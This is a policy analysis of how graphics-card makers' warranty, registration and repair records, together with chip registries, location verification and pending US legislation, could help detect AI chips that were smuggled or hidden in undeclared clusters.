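US export rules do not specifically require companies to keep warranty registrations or serial numbers for graphics cards. The record-keeping duties are in *Part 762* of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. The version in force in August 2026 exempts warranty certificates and mentions serial numbers only for certain firearms. But it covers contracts, correspondence, financial records and any other records about an export or a known re-export, and many of those documents contain serial numbers.

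The table applies that text to after-sale records. BIS has not ruled on these examples, so the less certain answers are interpretations.

| Record | Does the exporter have to keep it? |
|---|---|
| Invoice listing the serial numbers of 200 cards exported from the US to Malaysia | Yes |
| Paperwork for a replacement card sent abroad under the export exception for servicing | Yes |
| E-mails about repairing a card that the company knows someone re-exported | Probably |
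| Warranty certificate | No |
| Registration by an owner in Ohio who bought the card there | Probably not, because it doesn't concern an export |
| Website look-up log | Probably not, unless the company connects an entry with an export |

If a board partner makes a card in Asia and sells it in Europe, the answer depends on whether the US regulations apply to the card.

Companies must keep the required records for five years from the export, any known re-export or diversion, or the end of the transaction, whichever is latest. If a company exports a card in January 2024 and knows that someone diverted it in March 2026, it must keep the records until March 2031. Once a US agency asks for a record, even informally, the company can't destroy it without the agency's written permission, so an investigator with government backing should ask early.

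BIS encourages companies in the United States to cooperate voluntarily. If they don't, BIS can issue a subpoena and ask a federal court to enforce it. The search may still be slow, because the rules require a company that keeps scanned copies to be able to find a transaction by party, country or document number, but not by serial number.

BIS could make these rules much more useful with a small amendment adding AI chips to two existing provisions. These require companies to keep the serial numbers of certain exported firearms, and any warranty certificates issued for those firearms to addresses outside the United States.

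### Records in Taiwan and Singapore

MSI, ASUS and Gigabyte have their headquarters in Taiwan. Foreign companies, like American ones, must show BIS any records that its rules require them to keep, but BIS can't enforce that duty in Taiwan as it could in the United States. A subpoena to an American subsidiary is easier to enforce and should produce the subsidiary's own registration and repair records. However, the parent company may hold the worldwide shipping data, and lawyers could argue for months about whether the subsidiary controls that data.

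The US and Taiwan have no diplomatic relations, but their unofficial representative offices signed a mutual legal assistance agreement in 2002. American prosecutors can use it to ask Taiwan to obtain business records for a criminal case. The agreement therefore suits an investigation of a known batch of smuggled cards much better than a general search for server rooms.

Taiwan's prosecutors can also open their own cases, as they have over servers that allegedly entered China. But even full cooperation from Taiwan would leave out Zotac's records, because its parent company is in Singapore. An analyst who wants to combine the records of all four brands may need help from at least two governments, and from more if subsidiaries hold the registrations.

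### European limits on a new use of customer data

Records about European owners come under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law. Companies must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. To judge whether a new use is compatible, a company must consider how closely it relates to the original purpose, the context in which the company collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect the people concerned, and what safeguards are in place.

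A search for server rooms would have trouble passing that test. People who register a card for two extra years of warranty don't expect the maker to check whether they are running a computer cluster, and the search could lead the authorities to visit them. The maker could avoid the test by getting the owners' consent, but an operator hiding a cluster won't give it. The other option is an EU or national law that authorizes the search and is necessary and proportionate for an aim such as national security or fighting crime.

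The GDPR is more lenient about individual cases. According to its preamble, a company has a legitimate interest in reporting a possible crime, along with the relevant personal data, to the competent authority. Halden, the invented board partner, could probably report one suspicious address in Germany, but would find it much harder to justify sending its whole German customer file to Washington. An order from an American court or agency isn't enough by itself, because the GDPR recognizes such orders only under an international agreement. Halden might still find another legal basis for the transfer.

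The GDPR protects people rather than companies. "Kestrel Analytics, Hamburg" is not personal data, but the name and direct phone number of Kestrel's purchasing manager are. An analyst could therefore ask for only company names and business addresses, though this will miss operators who register cards in their employees' names. The analyst should also ask early, because the GDPR doesn't let companies keep personal data longer than they need it, and a maker may well delete registrations after the warranties end.

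### The privacy objection

Even a lawful search of a graphics card maker's files could be a bad idea, because nearly all the people in them are ordinary owners, and a government that can search the files for server rooms can also search them for other things. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed monitoring data-center chips to verify rules on training large AI models, but deliberately left out gaming cards. Enforcing such rules on all hardware would mean policing people's personal computers, which Shavit called "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

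Supporters of a search can reply that it needn't reveal much about ordinary owners. A maker could run the query itself and release only addresses with at least three claims in a year, a number that very few households with one card would reach by chance. It could narrow the query further to its fastest models, or to workstation and data-center cards. The second limit would exclude nearly all gamers, but it would also miss any server room full of GeForce cards.

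Narrow queries are a good reply to the fear of mass disclosure, but they don't satisfy people who object to the search itself, because the maker still has to go through everyone's records to find a few addresses. They also miss more sites than broad queries do, especially when an operator has spread its cards across several brands.

Makers could partly solve that problem without exchanging customer lists. Each would convert its addresses into codes with the same secret key and send one code per claim to a neutral organization, which would count how often each code appeared. The makers would then decode only the codes that reached the threshold. Different spellings of an address would produce different codes, so the makers would first have to agree on a format. The codes would remain personal data under the GDPR, at least while the makers hold them.

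### Purchase records, power supply and a visit

If the checks find no innocent cause for a cluster, the analyst should confirm it with the cheapest and least intrusive evidence first. That usually means looking at purchase records, then checking the building's power supply, then visiting.

Suppose Halden's repair file contains four claims in a year from one unit on an industrial estate near Lyon. The analyst traces the serial numbers through a distributor to a retailer that sold 120 RTX 5090s to a single company on two invoices. The analyst now knows who bought the cards and how many, and the unit looks unlikely to be a repair shop serving many customers. The operator need not learn of the inquiry if the retailer keeps it confidential.

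The unit's electrical connection limits how many cards can run there. Nvidia rates the RTX 5090 at 575 watts. If the other computer parts and the cooling add 40%, each card needs about 0.8 kilowatts, and 120 cards need about 97 kilowatts. The grid operator reports that the connection can supply only 40 kilowatts, so no more than about 50 of the cards can run at full power. If the company limits each card to 400 watts, as some operators do to save electricity, the unit could run about 71.

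Power data are better at ruling sites out than at identifying them. A cold store can use as much electricity as a server room, and the power used by 50 cards in a corner of a factory could go unnoticed in the factory's bill. A nearly constant load, day and night, is more consistent with AI training than with a bakery. The analyst may need a court order to see the meter readings, and a stronger justification if the address is a home.

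A visit comes last because it is the most intrusive step and warns the operator. In this example, the inspector finds 46 cards and a lease for a second unit, the obvious place to look for the other 74. Without the invoices, the inspector might have closed the case after counting 46 cards.

The operator should get as little notice of an inspection as possible, because an operator who knows the date can move hardware beforehand. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, criticizes a US bill for calling for "periodic" audits without making them random. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* warns that non-working replica servers can pass an inspection, as prosecutors allege happened in the Supermicro-linked case.

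### Refused maintenance and missing claims

BIS gives exporters a list of "red flags", signs that a customer may be planning to divert the goods. One is refusing routine installation, training or maintenance. The buyer of an expensive server normally wants help setting it up and keeping it running, but someone who plans to send it on to another country has good reason to keep technicians away from the delivery address. An exporter who sees a red flag should ask questions and hold the shipment until it gets a satisfactory explanation.

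A missing warranty claim is much weaker evidence of diversion than a customer's refusal of installation. The strength of either sign depends on how much more often it occurs with diverted goods than with legitimate ones. Suppose, to use invented figures, that half of the customers who divert servers decline installation, compared with 5% of honest customers. A refusal then multiplies the odds of diversion by ten. Refusals are useful evidence only if honest customers are much less likely to refuse than those who divert servers.

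Most cards that haven't been diverted produce no warranty claim in a given year. If 3% of cards fail each year and half of those failures lead to a claim, one card has a 98.5% chance of producing no claim. Even if diverted cards never produce claims, the absence of a claim from one card multiplies the odds of diversion by only 1 ÷ 0.985, or about 1.015. If 75 cards produce no claims, the factor is about 3, but it falls to 1.25 if only 10% of failures lead to a claim. The absence of claims is strong evidence only at very large sites whose operators say the hardware is running.

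A refusal also leaves better evidence, since a named customer turned down a seller's offer of installation on a particular date, often by e-mail. But the red flag is of little use for gaming cards, because hardly anyone offers to install them.

### A chip registry

A chip registry would record who owns each chip from the start, so nobody would have to reconstruct ownership from invoices and repairs. In Shavit's design, the countries that produce AI chips monitor the supply chain and account for every chip, so an owner can't secretly buy more chips than it declares. Inspectors examine a random sample of each owner's chips for traces of forbidden training runs.

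Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to start. Owners could declare their chips and let inspectors count them, or monitors could record new chips at the factories. Security cameras or a mechanism on the chip would then confirm that the chips had not moved. Inspections could begin immediately because they need no new technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centers. Scher and Thiergart also recommend whistleblower programs, which could expose an owner who never declared anything.

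Shavit warned in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might not be able to find them. Anyone who collected enough of these chips could train a model outside the monitoring system, which limits how small a training run the system could reliably detect. A registry that follows Shavit's design would also exclude gaming cards.

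### Location verification

Location verification can provide a recent location without anyone visiting the chip. *Location Verification for AI Chips* identifies methods based on signal delay as the most promising. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply took. Because nothing travels faster than light, the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server.

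Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds. Light travels about 1,500 km in that time, and the signal has to go there and back, so the chip is at most 750 km away. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, since the chip could be far away or nearby on a congested network. An operator can therefore make a chip seem farther away than it is but not nearer, unless somebody extracts its secret key, in which case, as Scher and Thiergart note, another device could answer in its place.

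The method should be fairly cheap. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes a former Intel firmware engineer who expects that Nvidia could add it through a firmware update with little work. It also cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 servers would give good accuracy worldwide. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100s.

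Even with good accuracy, this method only narrows a chip's location to an area the size of a city. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for compulsory checks, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives about 20 miles at best, a third-hand figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In optical fiber, an unexplained delay of a third of a millisecond can move the estimate by about 20 miles. The method can distinguish Malaysia from China, but not 200 chips in one building from 200 chips spread over five buildings in the same city.

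### Nvidia's service

In December 2025, Nvidia announced that it was developing an optional service for monitoring large numbers of GPUs, which it later released as Fleet Intelligence. A small program that the customer installs on each server sends data about the GPUs to Nvidia's cloud. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, the software estimates location from the delay in communication, about as precisely as ordinary internet geolocation.

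The service is free, but it covers only data-center GPUs from the Hopper generation (which includes the H100) onward. It excludes the older A100, as well as consumer cards such as the RTX 5090, even when they are installed in a server rack. The service also offers attestation, in which a GPU signs a report to prove that it is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration, but Nvidia supports this only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin data-center GPUs.

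On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the service monitors more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia will continue to check products at customers' sites. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia did not give a start date or a list of models, or explain what happens to a company that refuses.

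A smuggler can leave the program off the servers, so an optional service mostly confirms the location of honest customers' GPUs. A compulsory one is more useful because Nvidia can notice when GPUs fail to report. If Nvidia sold a neocloud 1,000 GPUs and only 900 report, it can ask about the other 100.

### The state of US legislation

The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check on advanced AI chips that leave the United States. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site would qualify, so BISI overstates the bill when it describes it as a shift to trackers on the chips themselves. According to the Center for AI Safety, the bill does not require a way to disable chips remotely.

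The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman cosponsoring the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but not in writing, that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia now plans to make its own location tool compulsory for some customers, so it is hard to argue that tracking is infeasible for its newest GPUs.

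The bill is likely to pass as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress has approved every year for more than half a century. In August, Semafor reported that the White House opposed the chip bill. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add it and two other chip bills to the defense package. His approval was the last one the bills' supporters needed from congressional leaders, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not passed the package by December 4.

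The March text covers chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country, so it would do little about a chip that is already abroad and stays with the same owner. A resale within that country could trigger the requirement, but a seller who wants to avoid it has reason to hide the sale.

### What after-sale records could add

| | After-sale records | Chip registry | Location verification |
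|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A sales region for nearly every card; an address for few | New data-center chips, and older ones that owners declare | Newer data-center GPUs that are online |
| Freshness | From days to years old | As recent as the last declaration or inspection | Up to date while the chip responds |
| Cost | Low, mostly for legal work and data cleaning | High if inspectors visit many sites | Low per chip, plus the trusted servers |
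| Privacy | Can expose ordinary gamers | Mostly concerns companies | Reveals an approximate location, and more if the software sends other data |
| Resistance to falsification | Weak, because owners supply many of the details | Good only with inspections | Good unless someone extracts a key |

Of these sources, only after-sale records already cover gaming cards, and they can also help with older data-center chips. A new registry could use them as a starting list. Suppose a government orders owners to declare a certain Halden card, and they declare 6,000. According to its shipping data, Halden sent 10,000 to distributors in the country. Its repair file lists another 150 undeclared cards that Halden scrapped or refunded, which leaves 3,850 unaccounted for. Some will have broken without a claim or left the country, and some owners will have ignored the order. The government could use registrations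 and invoices to find which buyers took the most undeclared cards.

The same records could help a registry stay accurate. When a maker replaces a broken card, the registry needs the new serial number, or it will eventually list cards that no longer exist. A repair return from an address the owner never declared would also be a good reason for an inspection.

Repair files can help with location verification by explaining why a chip has stopped responding. The chip might be broken, switched off or on its way to another country, and a repair file can show whether the maker has it. If a card comes in for repair from Shenzhen while its signed replies still come from Malaysia, somebody may have extracted its key. After-sale records can also narrow an approximate location to a street address, but only for cards with a registration, an invoice or a claim.
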